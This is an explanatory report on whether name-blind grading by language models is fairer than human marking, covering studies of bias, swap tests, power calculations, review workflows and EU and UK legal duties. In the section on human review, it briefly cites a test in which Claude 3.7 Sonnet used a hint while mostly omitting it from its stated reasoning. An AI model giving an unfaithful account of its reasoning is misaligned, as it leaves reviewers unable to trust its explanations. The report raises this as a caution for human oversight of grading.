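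For work that counts towards a grade, a teacher can get most of the benefit of anonymous grading by scoring every answer with names hidden, recording the scores, and only then revealing the names to write comments. This takes longer, and it works only if the teacher doesn't adjust the scores after seeing the names. If the teacher finds a real scoring mistake while writing comments, the same mistake may affect other answers, so the teacher should recheck that point for the whole class, not just for the student whose name prompted a second look.

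## Whether automated grading without names is fairer than a human marker

Teachers and language models can both grade answers with or without students' names. People who recommend automated grading as the fair option are usually comparing a model that never receives names with a teacher who knows the class. That comparison changes both the marker and whether names are visible, so a difference in fairness could come from either.

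### Two sources of bias in four arrangements

It helps to split the bias against a group into two parts:

total bias = identity part + text part

One part of grading bias comes from names and other identity cues, and another comes from the wording and content of the answer. Hiding names removes only the first part.

The table uses invented numbers for a teacher and two models. Each number is how many points lower, out of 100, group B scores than group A on answers that deserve the same score.

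| Arrangement | Identity part | Text part | Total bias against B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, names visible | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Teacher, names hidden | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Model X, names visible | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Model X, names hidden | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Model Y, names visible | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Model Y, names hidden | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Without students' names, model X is fairer than the teacher, whether or not the teacher sees the names. Model Y, also grading without names, is less fair than a teacher who sees them. A school that replaced such a teacher with model X would reduce the bias from 3 points to 1, but hiding the names from the teacher would already reduce it to 2.

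The two parts can also have opposite signs. *Discrimination in Grading? Evidence on Teachers' Evaluation Bias Toward Minority Students* (Bredtmann, Otten and Vonnahme, 2026) found that ethnic minority students in Germany were less far behind in ratings by teachers who knew them than in anonymously graded tests. Teachers may be giving these students the benefit of the doubt, but their ratings may also reward things that a test doesn't measure. If the teacher in the table added 1.5 points for group B instead of taking off 1, the total with names visible would be −1.5 + 2 = 0.5, and hiding the names would raise it to 2.

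The named marks are still unfair to individual students. If half of group B writes in dialect and the teacher takes 4 points off each dialect answer, the average penalty is 2 points. With the bonus, a student in group B who writes formal English gains 1.5 points, while one who writes in dialect still loses 2.5.

Adding the parts together is also a simplification, because a teacher might use what she knows about a student only when a sentence is unclear. The name would then affect the grades of only some answers.

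In real universities, the bias from knowing a student's identity seems to be small on average. Hiding names raised women's grades by about 0.035 SD at Stockholm and had a negligible effect at the British university. Bias from how an answer is written can be much larger, at least for models. Jadhav and colleagues found penalties of up to 1.9 points out of 10 for informally written essays even when no identity was given, but almost none in mathematics. Whether a model grading without names is fairer than a human marker therefore depends mainly on which of them is less biased by the writing.

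### What an answer without a name still reveals

The split holds only if hiding the name also hides the student's identity. But a model might infer a student's background from the writing and treat the answer as if that background had been stated.

For *Does the Prompt-Based Large Language Model Recognize Students’ Demographics and Introduce Bias*, Kaixun Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for this in 5,592 argumentative essays on six topics by American students in grades 6 to 12. In one session, GPT-4o guessed whether the writer was a native English speaker or answered "uncertain". In a separate session, it scored the essay from 1 to 6.

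GPT-4o's guesses about first language were right about 82% of the time, averaged over the topics. Always answering "native" would have been right more often, because about 90% of the writers were native speakers. On five of the six topics, that answer would have been right 93% to 97% of the time, compared with 75% to 87% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o did better only on an essay about distance learning, where a quarter of the writers were non-native (86% against 75%).

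On one topic, GPT-4o guessed wrong about whether the writer was a native speaker on about 190 essays. Only 37 of the writers on that topic were non-native, so it must have labelled more than 150 native speakers as non-native. These students may have made many mistakes or written in a dialect. If a grader acts on such guesses, it will sometimes apply a stereotype to students who don't belong to the group.

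GPT-4o guessed gender much less often, answering "uncertain" for about 92% of the essays. About 92% of its guesses were right. Yang and colleagues found almost no gender bias in the scores.

For first language, they found more bias in the scores when GPT-4o had guessed it correctly. In those cases, its average scoring error was about 0.21 points larger for non-native writers than for native ones. When it had guessed wrongly or was uncertain, the error was 0.04 points smaller for non-native writers. These figures measure only the size of the errors, not whether non-native writers got too little credit or too much.

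The scoring gap between native and non-native writers could be larger when GPT-4o guesses their status correctly, even if its scoring doesn't depend on recognising who is non-native. The correctly guessed non-native writers are presumably those whose English sounds non-native, and the correctly guessed native writers are those who sound native, so comparing them compares the two most different kinds of writing in the collection. The wrongly guessed essays come from non-native writers who sound native and native writers who don't. If GPT-4o simply makes more scoring errors on unusual English, the gap will be larger among the correctly guessed essays than among the wrongly guessed ones.

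A swap test could help distinguish these explanations. A tester would score each essay twice, once with a line saying the writer is a native speaker and once with a line saying the writer isn't. Contradicting a guess about the writer should shrink the bias if that guess causes it, but should make little difference if the language does. The distinction doesn't matter to a teacher deciding only whether to remove names, because removing them addresses neither cause.

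In an older study using the same collection of essays, *Can Language Models Guess Your Identity*, Kwako and Ormerod (2024) trained XLNet, a 2019 model, on about 12,400 essays and tested it on about 10,400 others. Among students with the same human score, XLNet scored girls 0.06 SD higher than boys and Black students 0.07 SD lower than White students. Both differences were in the same direction as the gaps in the human scores, so they may partly be an artefact of matching students on imperfect human marks.

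Kwako and Ormerod also tried to predict each student's group from the numbers XLNet computes internally before it produces a score. Agreement between the predicted and actual groups was mostly only slightly better than chance. The exception was English learners on the distance-learning essay, where agreement was 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect. That is also the topic on which GPT-4o's guesses beat the lazy strategy. Something about these essays seems to make English learners easy to identify, so the results are weaker evidence about other questions. Even on this topic, as Kwako and Ormerod acknowledge, the information could be present inside the model without affecting the score.

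Short answers probably reveal less about the student than essays do, because they contain fewer words. Nobody seems to have measured how much a model can infer about a student from a sentence or two.

### Shops and hobbies in mathematics work

Students also reveal things about themselves through the examples they use. *Dollar General or Whole Foods*, a conference paper from April 2026, tested whether such details affect mathematics grades. One sample of student work mentioned Whole Foods (an expensive American supermarket), a Tesla and violin recitals. The other mentioned Dollar General (a discount chain), a pickup truck and quinceañeras (parties many Latin American families hold for a girl's fifteenth birthday). Each sample had four correct answers out of six, so both deserved 67%. Eight models graded each sample 30 times, for a total of 480 gradings.

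| Model | Score for the Dollar General sample minus score for the Whole Foods sample |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −10.17 points |
| GPT-4 Turbo | −2.13 points |
| GPT-4o mini | +1.00 point (not statistically significant) |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Nano, Claude Haiku 3, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0 |

Averaged over all eight models, the poorer-sounding student lost 1.4 points, and about nine-tenths of that came from Gemini 2.0 Flash.

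The five zeros don't show that those models are fair, because each model gave full marks to both samples in every run even though a third of the answers were wrong. This is a *ceiling effect*, which occurs when everyone gets the highest possible score and the test has no room to show a difference. A model that misses both errors in six answers is a poor grader of this work, and these results don't show how it would treat the two students if it noticed the errors.

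The shops may not have caused the ten-point gap. In the pair of questions that the paper prints, each student buys three packages at $8.99 and pays with a $50 bill. The Whole Foods student gives the correct answer, $23.03, but the Dollar General student's answer reads "$23.0". This may be a typing error in the paper only. If the models also received it, though, a grader could reasonably take marks off for an incomplete answer. One answer in six is worth 16.7 points, so a model that rejected this one in some runs, or gave it partial credit, could produce a gap of around ten points even if it ignored the shops.

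Even without that problem, the test used only one pair of samples, so the result may not hold for other work by poorer students. The details also differ in more than income, since quinceañeras suggest ethnicity. All eight models are from before 2026. A better test would use dozens of pairs, check them character by character, and include errors that the models can find.

### Humans and models marking the same work

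To test whether humans or a model grade the text more fairly, researchers would need to give both the same answers, change one cue, and compare how much their scores change. One line of research comes close. In an earlier experiment, human markers scored versions of an essay and penalised African American English grammar more steeply than they penalised bad writing. *Language Models and Dialect Differences* (Ocumpaugh, Liu and Zambrano, 2025) built on that work with GPT-4. According to Siedahmed and colleagues, who include Ocumpaugh, the chatbot's scores were slightly less biased than the humans' scores.

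GPT-4's comments were worse. It misidentified parts of speech, so it struggled to explain what was wrong with a sentence, and its feedback concentrated on sentences in dialect. A follow-up study varied the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. At low temperatures, GPT-4 consistently and correctly scored bad essays below good essays with dialect features. But its grammatical analysis did not improve further, and its feedback improved only at higher temperatures, where it was still biased.

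This result is the closest to a direct answer, and it favours the model. However, the summary gives no figure for "slightly", and the result concerns one dialect, an essay and a model from 2023. It also covers only bias from the text, so a teacher who could see names might have been more or less biased than these markers.

Other comparisons use human scores as the baseline, so they can show that humans and models differ but not which is fairer. In the ETS study that The Hechinger Report described, neither the human raters nor GPT-4o was given the students' race. Hiding identities therefore could not have prevented the extra quarter-point penalty for Asian American students.

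*Cyborg Data* (2025) reports that a model given a limited number of human-scored essays marked English learners, students with disabilities and poorer students more harshly than human raters did for the same work. American Indian and Alaska Native students scored about 0.11 SD lower with the model. One explanation in the paper is that the model avoided high scores. That would lower the average, but it should mainly hurt groups with many high scores, and the groups marked down here tend to have fewer. Another explanation, that the model was stricter about small grammar and spelling errors, fits better.

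Some studies compare human markers with ChatGPT but don't test which is fairer. In *Grading the Graders*, Wetzler, Cassidy and colleagues (2024) had eight instructors and ChatGPT score the same 186 essays, with identifying details removed, to compare how severely they graded. In *Man vs Machine*, Chevalier, Orzech and Stankov (2024) ran a randomised experiment at a university in which neither students nor instructors knew whether feedback came from a person or from ChatGPT. According to a summary by IZA, the economics institute that published the paper, students who got GPT-4's feedback did as well on their next assignment as those who got human feedback, while those who got GPT-3.5's did worse. Both versions tended to grade more generously than the instructors. The experiment compared grades overall, so it doesn't show whether one group of students gained more than another.

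No school or university seems to have run a field trial comparing bias between groups in blind automated grading with that of human markers. *Teacher Biases and AI* (2026), a related experiment that Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali registered in January, is meant to give 3,000 teachers a real student's handwritten work under randomly chosen names. A third of the teachers are to mark alone, a third with an ordinary chatbot, and a third with an assistant that the researchers have set up to be either fair or harsh. The trial was due to end on July 10, 2026, but no results seem to be public yet, and EducationHQ still lists the effect of AI on teachers' grading biases among the team's future projects. Because teachers who can see the name will still decide the final mark, the trial could show whether a chatbot reduces their bias related to student identity, but not how fair the chatbot is by itself.

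Scores that a model gives without seeing names could also help measure bias in human markers. Economists such as Lavy have compared teachers' marks with blind exam marks, which are expensive and usually come from a different exam. A model could score the same work that the teacher marked. No economics paper seems to have used machine scores this way.

The closest example comes from medical training. *Assessing Group-level Gender Bias in Professional Evaluations* (2022) used a language model to predict medical students' scores from their assessors' written comments, then compared the predictions with the actual scores. Relative to these predictions, male assessors scored female students slightly higher than female assessors did. The effect was marginal, and the paper finds no clear evidence of gender bias.

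The method can miss some bias because a model trained on marked work copies the markers' penalties for the text. The difference between its scores and theirs will show only how the names affected the markers' scores. In the medical study, the assessors also wrote the comments, so the comparison would have missed any bias that affected the comment and the score equally.

### Familiarity, fatigue and marking order

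Without a field trial, the case for automated grading rests partly on influences that affect human markers but need not affect a model, such as familiarity with the student. Some of the most relevant human evidence on familiarity comes from *Considerate, Unfair, or Just Fatigued* (Gurung, Botelho and colleagues, 2022), which used short explanations in school mathematics. Nine teachers first marked their own students' answers from 0 to 4 with names visible. About a month later, they marked 98 of those answers again without names, mixed in with answers from other classes.

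On average, the teachers gave 0.16 points more when they knew the student, but the margin of error runs from 0.14 points less to 0.46 points more. Six teachers were more generous when they could see names, and three were stricter. The teachers didn't mark any answers twice with names visible, so some of the change could be due to the month between markings. In interviews, the teachers said they considered context when marking, and several mentioned encouraging students or rewarding effort. One planned to mark anonymously from then on, but others didn't want to because knowing the student helped them write better feedback.

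A teacher's familiarity with students can help the ones we might worry about. A teacher who adds half a point to keep a discouraged student going is still biased under this report's definition, because effort isn't the target skill. But replacing her with a grader that can't see names would lower that student's marks.

The teachers also often disagreed with their own earlier marks. Agreement between their first and second marks ranged from 0.23 to 0.74, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most of the differences were a single point. A model that returns nearly the same mark every time would make students' marks depend less on luck.

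The evidence that fatigue affects human marking is mixed, which weakens it as an argument for automated grading. Gurung and colleagues examined 219,189 marked answers in the order teachers had marked them and found little change in the average or spread of marks as a session went on. *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias* (Pei, Wang and Li, 2023) found that graders at a large American university gave lower marks as they worked through a pile. Canvas, the course software, sorts students alphabetically by default, and KQED reports that those with surnames beginning with U to Z lost about 0.6 points out of 100.

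These findings are compatible because the same effect would be about 0.02 points on a scale from 0 to 4, too small to notice in a graph of average marks. The effect is still unfair, but markers can remove it by shuffling the pile, without using a model.

Holding every student to the same standard matters more. If one teacher in a department accepts "germs" for "bacteria" and another doesn't, students' marks depend on which teacher they have. Where classes differ by income or ethnicity, as they do in many schools that sort students by ability, this leads to a difference in marks between those groups. An automated grader using one rubric removes that difference, as does having one teacher mark the same question for every class, if the department can spare the time.

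For short answers with clear, checkable points, a model that can't see students' names is probably at least as fair as a teacher who can. The best evidence is that wording had little effect on models' mathematics scores. The evidence doesn't justify the same confidence for explanations that take judgement to grade, especially those by students with weaker English.

### When every student gets the same error

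A student normally has many markers over the years. Some are hard on dialect, some don't notice it, and a few may like it. These differences are unfair from one assignment to the next, but they partly average out. Suppose markers' penalties for dialect have an average of 1 point and an SD of 1 point. For a student with n independent markers:

SD of the student's average penalty = 1 / √n

With nine markers, the SD is a third of a point, so nearly every student's average penalty falls between about 0.3 and 1.7 points. If one model replaces all nine, with a penalty drawn from the same range, the expected penalty is still 1 point, but there are no other markers' penalties to average it with. The model's penalty might be zero for everyone, which would be a great improvement, or 3 points in every subject and every year.

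Relying on one model also makes its errors harder for students to escape. If a student appeals and the school runs the answer through the same model, it will probably make the same error again. If several colleges use that model to score an entrance task, a student it underrates will get too low a score at all of them.

The comparison makes human markers look somewhat fairer than they are, because their errors aren't independent. Teachers who trained in the same system may dislike the same dialect. The shared part of their error is the 1-point average, and adding more markers won't reduce it.

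Corsi and colleagues note that averaging scores from a panel of models should in principle remove errors peculiar to each model, as second marking does for people. It won't remove errors the models share. In Feser and Tschisgale's physics study, all eleven scoring systems were more likely to underrate students with weaker language, so a panel of them would have too.

Some errors that an automated grader repeats across students affect too few of them to show up in group averages. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026) found no bias by gender or language background across the full sample in systems for scoring a French test. But the system had trouble with one writer's habit of putting an accent on the letter e where none belonged, although a native speaker could read the text easily. A human marker would work out the habit within a line or two. Every writer with that habit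 would face the same problem with the system, and a table of results would not show them as a group.

A model's errors can also carry over to graders trained on its scores, even if nobody uses the original model again. In *Cyborg Data*, the harsh scores for English learners and poorer students were meant to train another scoring model.

Teachers who check the marks may not stop a shared error either, particularly a harsh one. Silicon Canals describes an experiment that Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos published in June 2026, in which 1,339 Greek teachers saw an exercise with a plainly wrong mark. When the work deserved 8 out of 10 and the suggested mark was 5, teachers on average corrected only part of the error, and slightly less of it if they thought the mark came from an algorithm. Their marks were then an average of 1.6 points from the fair mark, compared with 1.4 points if they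 thought a colleague had suggested it.

On the other hand, an error repeated across many students is much easier to detect. Suppose a half-point penalty affects 5% of students, and the differences between the given marks and careful reference marks have an SD of 1 point. A teacher with 120 students has six affected answers. Their average difference has a margin of error of 1.96 / √6 = 0.8 points, so the teacher couldn't distinguish the penalty from chance, even with perfect records. An automated grader with 100,000 students has 5,000 affected answers. Experts would need to re-mark only 400 of them to reduce the margin to 0.1 points, which is small enough to detect the penalty clearly.

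Automated grading is also easier to correct. If the rubric doesn't accept an everyday word, one change fixes the problem for every later student, and the school can regrade the earlier answers overnight. Persuading hundreds of teachers to stop penalising the same word would take years. But a school gets this advantage only if someone re-marks those 400 answers, and a teacher who grades one class with a chatbot will never have that many.

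## Testing a grader and keeping human review fair

A teacher with one class can test whether a name or a change of wording affects a grader's scores. Testing whether the grader underrates a group of real students takes far more answers than one class writes, so a department, an exam board or a university has to do it. Both tests can use past answers, so a school can run them before the grader marks work that counts.

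### A procedure for testing

1. Take the students' identities out of the files. Give each answer a random code, and keep the list that links codes to names away from the grader. Names turn up in file names, page headers, email signatures, tracked changes and the "author" field that word processors store with a document. Copying only the text of the answer into a new file removes most of them. Search the text for names on the class list too, but look at each match, because deleting every "Grace" would spoil an answer about Calvin.
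2. Write down the exact model version, prompt, rubric and settings. Decide in advance which cues to test and how large an effect would matter, because someone who tries twenty cues will probably find a "significant" one by luck.
3. Run swap tests on past answers, especially partly correct ones. Use several invented names for each group, since a model may react to one particular name. If the swap changes the dialect, someone who knows the dialect should write the second version, and someone else should check that the content is the same.
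4. Score every version three to five times, each time in a fresh session, and average the results.
5. Have people mark a random sample of the original answers without seeing names or the grader's scores, then work out the group gap against those marks.
6. Keep the test answers, and repeat the tests after any change to the model, prompt or rubric. Repeat them every term anyway, since a company can update the model behind a chatbot without telling its users.

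If a school always removes names, swapping names only tests what happens when removal fails, so the wording swaps matter more. If the grader fails a test, the teacher can revise the rubric and test again, or mark that question by hand.

### How many answers each test needs

The *power* of a test is the chance that it detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers usually aim for 80%. With the usual 5% threshold for significance, the numbers needed are:

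pairs for a swap test = (2.8 × SD of the differences ÷ effect)²

students in each group = 2 × (2.8 × SD ÷ gap)²

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which comes from the 5% threshold, and 0.84, which comes from the 80% power.

| Test | Effect to detect | Number needed |
|---|---|---|
| Swap test, differences with an SD of 0.5 points | 0.1 points | about 200 pairs |
| Swap test, differences with an SD of 0.5 points | 0.05 points | about 785 pairs |
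| Comparison of two groups | 0.1 SD | about 1,570 students in each |
| Comparison of two groups | 0.2 SD | about 390 students in each |
| Comparison of two groups | 0.5 SD | about 63 students in each |

A class of 30 students who each answer seven questions produces 210 answers, enough for a swap test to detect a 0.1-point effect. The teacher can put any name on any answer, so the class doesn't need to include anyone from the group in question. With 200 pairs, the average difference has a margin of error of about 0.07 points. If the measured difference is 0.02 points, the teacher can rule out a penalty of 0.1 points, at least for those questions and that cue.

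Scoring each version several times can reduce the number of pairs needed. If the whole 0.5-point spread is random error, averaging four runs of each version halves it, and about 50 pairs are enough. But a cue probably shifts some answers' scores more than others, and repeated scoring doesn't reduce that part of the spread.

The group comparison needs real members of both groups, and their answers differ in quality for all sorts of reasons. Suppose six of the 30 students belong to a minority. The smallest gap that the class could reliably detect is:

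2.8 × √(1/6 + 1/24) ≈ 1.3 SD

That is 13 points on an exam where marks have a standard deviation of 10. Using seven answers from each student would help, but much less than having seven times as many students, because one student's answers tend to be similar.

With blind human marks, the comparison needs fewer students. The SD in the formula is then the SD of the differences between the grader's score and the human mark. If that is half the SD of the scores, detecting a gap of 0.1 SD in scores takes only about 390 students in each group, though someone has to mark nearly 800 answers blind.

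Even a whole university may have too few students to detect a grading gap for a small minority. If the group makes up 5% of students, detecting a gap of 0.1 SD takes about 16,500 students, including about 830 from the group. Adding more students from the majority hardly helps. With only 40 students in the group, the margin of error would be at least 0.3 SD, so the university should report that margin rather than count "no significant difference" as a pass.

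It can also pool results from several years or institutions if they used the same grader, prompt and rubric. Wording swaps still work for a small group if someone can write its typical phrasing convincingly. A marker who knows the group's dialect or culture could also read all 40 students' answers. This would take a day or two and might reveal a problem that doesn't show up in averages.

### Cambridge's case for human examiners

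Exam boards have enough answers to run all of these tests. *The ethics of deploying Large Language Models in high-stakes automarking* (Morley and Walland, 2025) considers how a board might use them. Both researchers work for Cambridge University Press & Assessment, which runs school exams. In one of their invented scenarios, a grader gives girls lower marks than boys for equally good work because it has learned to reward phrases that boys use more often. Hiding names would not help, so they recommend swapping wording that is typical of a group but irrelevant to the skill being tested, and perhaps using only models whose marks barely change when the wording is swapped.

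Once a grader is in use, they would keep checking whether it is harsher on some groups, and compare its marks with human marks that the board has already screened for bias. They also suggest measuring how much each word in an answer contributes to the mark, then checking the influential words against lists of words that particular groups tend to use. They acknowledge that this method is superficial, because it doesn't show how a model weighs words in combination.

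Morley and Walland conclude that human examiners have more potential to be trustworthy. They cite several British studies that found no bias by students' sex or ethnicity in exam marking, and credit training, detailed mark schemes and the monitoring of examiners. Exam boards slip *seed scripts*, answers with an agreed mark, into each examiner's pile to catch anyone whose marking drifts too far from the standard.

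This is a reasonable defence of well-run exam boards, though most of those studies are from 1983 to 2002. It applies much less to a teacher marking alone, without a training session or seed scripts. The accompanying claim that we can generally trust examiners who say they have allowed for their own biases seems too generous, given that Malouff overmarked a thesis in good faith.

### How a reviewer can undo the blinding

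Many schools will have a teacher review the grader's scores. If the review screen shows students' names, the final mark is no longer blind, even though the grader's score was.

Bias can come from which scores the teacher chooses to change. Suppose the grader wrongly takes a point off 20% of answers in each of two groups. The teacher corrects 60% of these errors for group A but only 30% for group B, because she thinks of group A's students as strong and so sees their low scores as mistakes. After her review, group A loses an average of 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 points per answer and group B loses 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. The grader treated the groups equally, so the whole 0.06-point gap comes from the review.

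A reviewer can also accept the proposed score. *Anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to a number one has already seen, affected the Greek teachers who reviewed deliberately wrong marks in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026). A list next to each exercise labelled each of its five parts correct or incorrect, so the teachers could work out the fair mark by counting. Even so, they only partly corrected marks that were too low, especially when they thought an algorithm had proposed them.

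Goulas and colleagues report that the algorithm label made the remaining error 22% larger. That figure comes from a statistical model, and the plain averages differ by about 14%. When the proposed mark was three points too high, the label made no clear difference. Teachers rated the algorithm well below the colleague for ability and fairness, yet let more of its harsh marks stand. The effect was strongest among younger, highly educated teachers who were confident with technology, and these teachers are probably also the most likely to use a grader.

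A grader that underrates students with weak English therefore makes the kind of error that reviewers correct less well when it comes from a machine. But the experiment didn't vary who the student was, and each teacher reviewed one exercise by a student they would never meet. Teachers may take more care with their own classes. One maths teacher quoted in *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025) found AI comments useful only if they matched what the teacher would have written, because "otherwise I have to re-do it anyway."

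*How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, a registered trial, tests whether a short rationale helps teachers accept correct grades and reject wrong ones. Like *Teacher Biases and AI*, it seems to have no public results yet.

A grader's rationale could do harm by making a wrong score more persuasive. Morley and Walland cite an Anthropic test in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint to answer questions but, on one set of questions, mentioned it in its reasoning only about 30% of the time. If a reviewer finds no sign of bias in a grader's reasoning, that is therefore only weak evidence that the score is unbiased.

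### Anonymous scans in a Brussels mathematics course

In *Human-in-the-Loop LLM Grading for Handwritten Mathematics Assessments*, Vanhoyweghen, Holst and colleagues (2026) hid students' names from both the model and the reviewer. They used their grading system in two undergraduate courses at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, for six ten-minute tests that together added at most one point to a final grade out of 20.

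Students filled in bubbles for their student number and wrote their answers in marked boxes. Software cut the boxes out of the scans, so GPT-5.1 received an image of the handwritten mathematics with no identifying details. The model also received the question, a worked solution and a points rubric, and it scored each answer five times. A person then saw the anonymous answer, the five scores and the model's reasoning, and either accepted the highest score or changed it.

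Six experienced graders took about 23% less time with the model's scores than without them (95% interval 1% to 41%), though the paper's introduction gives a more conservative estimate of 16%. Neither figure includes the time spent writing and repeatedly revising the rubrics. One early rubric gave 4 points out of 10 for "factoring correctly", and the model awarded them for any factorisation, even one that didn't help solve the problem. A department that reuses questions every year can spread the rubric work over several years, but a teacher who writes a new quiz each week may save no time.

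On most questions, the graders agreed with GPT-5.1 about as closely as two people marking by hand agreed with each other, or more closely. However, the graders had already seen the model's scores, and Vanhoyweghen and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern looks like anchoring. In about 3% of comparisons, the person and the model were further apart than the two people ever were.

No threshold for disagreement among the five runs reliably separated these errors from harmless variation. Flagging uncertain cases for a person to review, which Sapkota and Murshed also recommend, is therefore not enough by itself. A small spot check is not enough either, because at a rate of 3%, a random sample of 30 answers has a 40% chance of containing none of the large errors. For marks that matter, a person needs to read every answer.

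The paper concludes that the workflow maintains fairness, but it didn't measure bias between groups. Its analyses cover grading time, agreement and how to combine the five scores, and none separates students by sex, first language or any other characteristic. The students' handwriting was also still visible.

Taking the highest of five scores could even create a gap between groups. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues chose this rule to protect students from scores that were too low. But for normally distributed scores, the highest of five is on average 1.16 SD above their mean, so students whose scores vary most between runs gain the most. If the SD between runs is 0.2 points for group A and 0.6 for group B, their scores rise by 0.23 and 0.70 points for work of the same quality. Such a difference in variation is plausible, because Meng and colleagues found that second-language errors made essay scores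 less predictable. The median avoids this problem, and in Brussels it agreed slightly better with the graders in most comparisons.

### A review order that keeps names hidden

The best protection against anchoring is for the person to mark before seeing the model's mark. In *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for Ofqual, the exams regulator for England, Williamson (2026) warns that people may check a mark less well than they would have set one. The paper adds that having the person and the model mark in parallel "avoids anchoring" (both points as quoted in Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card*, 2026).

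For work that counts towards a grade, a department could use this order:

1. A person marks each answer under its code, without seeing the name or the grader's score. The grader scores it separately.
2. Where the two scores differ by more than an agreed amount, a second person rereads the answer against the rubric. That person sees both scores but not which one came from the model.
3. Anyone who changes a score writes down the point in the rubric that justifies the change.
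4. The department locks the scores and only then matches the codes to names.
5. Teachers write their personal comments, and someone checks whether the changes in steps 2 and 3 raised or lowered one group's scores more than another's.

This saves no marking time, because a person still marks everything, but it adds a second opinion on every answer, which few departments could otherwise afford. *Assessing instructor-AI cooperation for grading essay-type questions in an introductory sociology course* (2025) tried a similar idea on 70 handwritten exams with six questions each, using disagreements between the instructor and GPT to look for inconsistent marking. For a weekly quiz, a teacher could mark a random sample of answers first, compare those marks with the grader's scores, and then review the grader's scores for the rest with names hidden. This is quicker, but seeing the grader's scores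 first could influence the teacher's judgement of most answers.

Appeals should follow the same principles. Students need to know that a model helped to mark their work and how to challenge the result. If a student appeals, someone who was not involved in the original marking should re-mark the answer under its code, without seeing either earlier score. Mixing in a few unchallenged answers keeps the marker from knowing which one was appealed. If the student has made an argument about the content, a colleague can pass it on, without personal details, after the new mark is recorded.

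If an appeal uncovers a mistake in the rubric or the grader, the department should rescore that point for every student, because those who appeal are likely to be more confident or to have parents who know how the system works.

### Legal and regulatory duties

The EU's AI Act classifies systems intended to evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk. The rules for such systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, amended the Act. The new date for education is December 2, 2027, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. From then on, a school that uses a high-risk grader will have to assign competent people to oversee it, keep its logs and tell students that it is used in decisions about them. The Act exempts some systems that only prepare for or check a person's assessment,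 so these duties may not apply to a model that looks for inconsistencies in finished human marks, but they probably will apply to one that proposes the marks.

Comparing scores by ethnicity, religion or disability means processing data that EU law treats as especially sensitive. The Act originally let providers of high-risk systems do this to detect and correct bias. The amendment extends the permission to organisations that use the systems, such as schools, but only in exceptional cases, where strictly necessary and with strict safeguards. A swap test with invented names needs no such data, which is another reason to start with one.

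Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions, such as when the person gives explicit consent, come with safeguards that include the rights to have a human intervene and to contest the decision. A practice quiz is unlikely to have such effects, but a mark that decides whether someone graduates probably would. The rule could apply even when a teacher approves the mark without reading the answer, because in 2023 the EU's highest court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The UK relaxed its own version of the rule in 2025 but kept the rights to human intervention and to challenge a decision.

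Ofqual doesn't allow AI to be the sole marker for the qualifications it regulates in England, such as GCSEs and A levels. Ofqual (2024) set out its approach to AI in a policy paper, which it updated on July 16, 2026. In its announcement of the update, reproduced in BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, Ofqual said the regulatory approach "remains the same". Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* explains that Ofqual defines an assessor as a person. Gateway, which awards vocational qualifications, also applies the sole-marker rule to work that schools and colleges mark themselves.

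Williamson is more open to using AI to check human marking, and describes Ofqual as particularly supportive of work on this. Williamson finds no general case yet that AI marking is valid in high-stakes exams, and calls for evidence specific to each qualification and its students. Appeals are another obstacle. In Sky News' *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026), Ofqual's head, Sir Ian Bauckham, warned that the current system, in which students can request a second human review, would be "complex and difficult" to run if AI had been the primary marker.

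Ofqual doesn't regulate university degrees, but universities in England and Wales have their own reason to keep a person in charge of grading. The Office of the Independent Adjudicator, which handles students' complaints, can't overturn academic judgements. Jim Dickinson argues in Wonkhe that this protects a grade only if an expert has looked at the work and formed a view. Students can therefore still challenge a grade by arguing that no expert judged the work.

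In a case the adjudicator published in 2025, an MBA student claimed that AI had written the feedback on a dissertation. The university denied this, and the adjudicator found it reasonable to give the marker's account of the marking more weight than an AI detector's output. A marker who had only approved a model's score would have a much weaker account to give.
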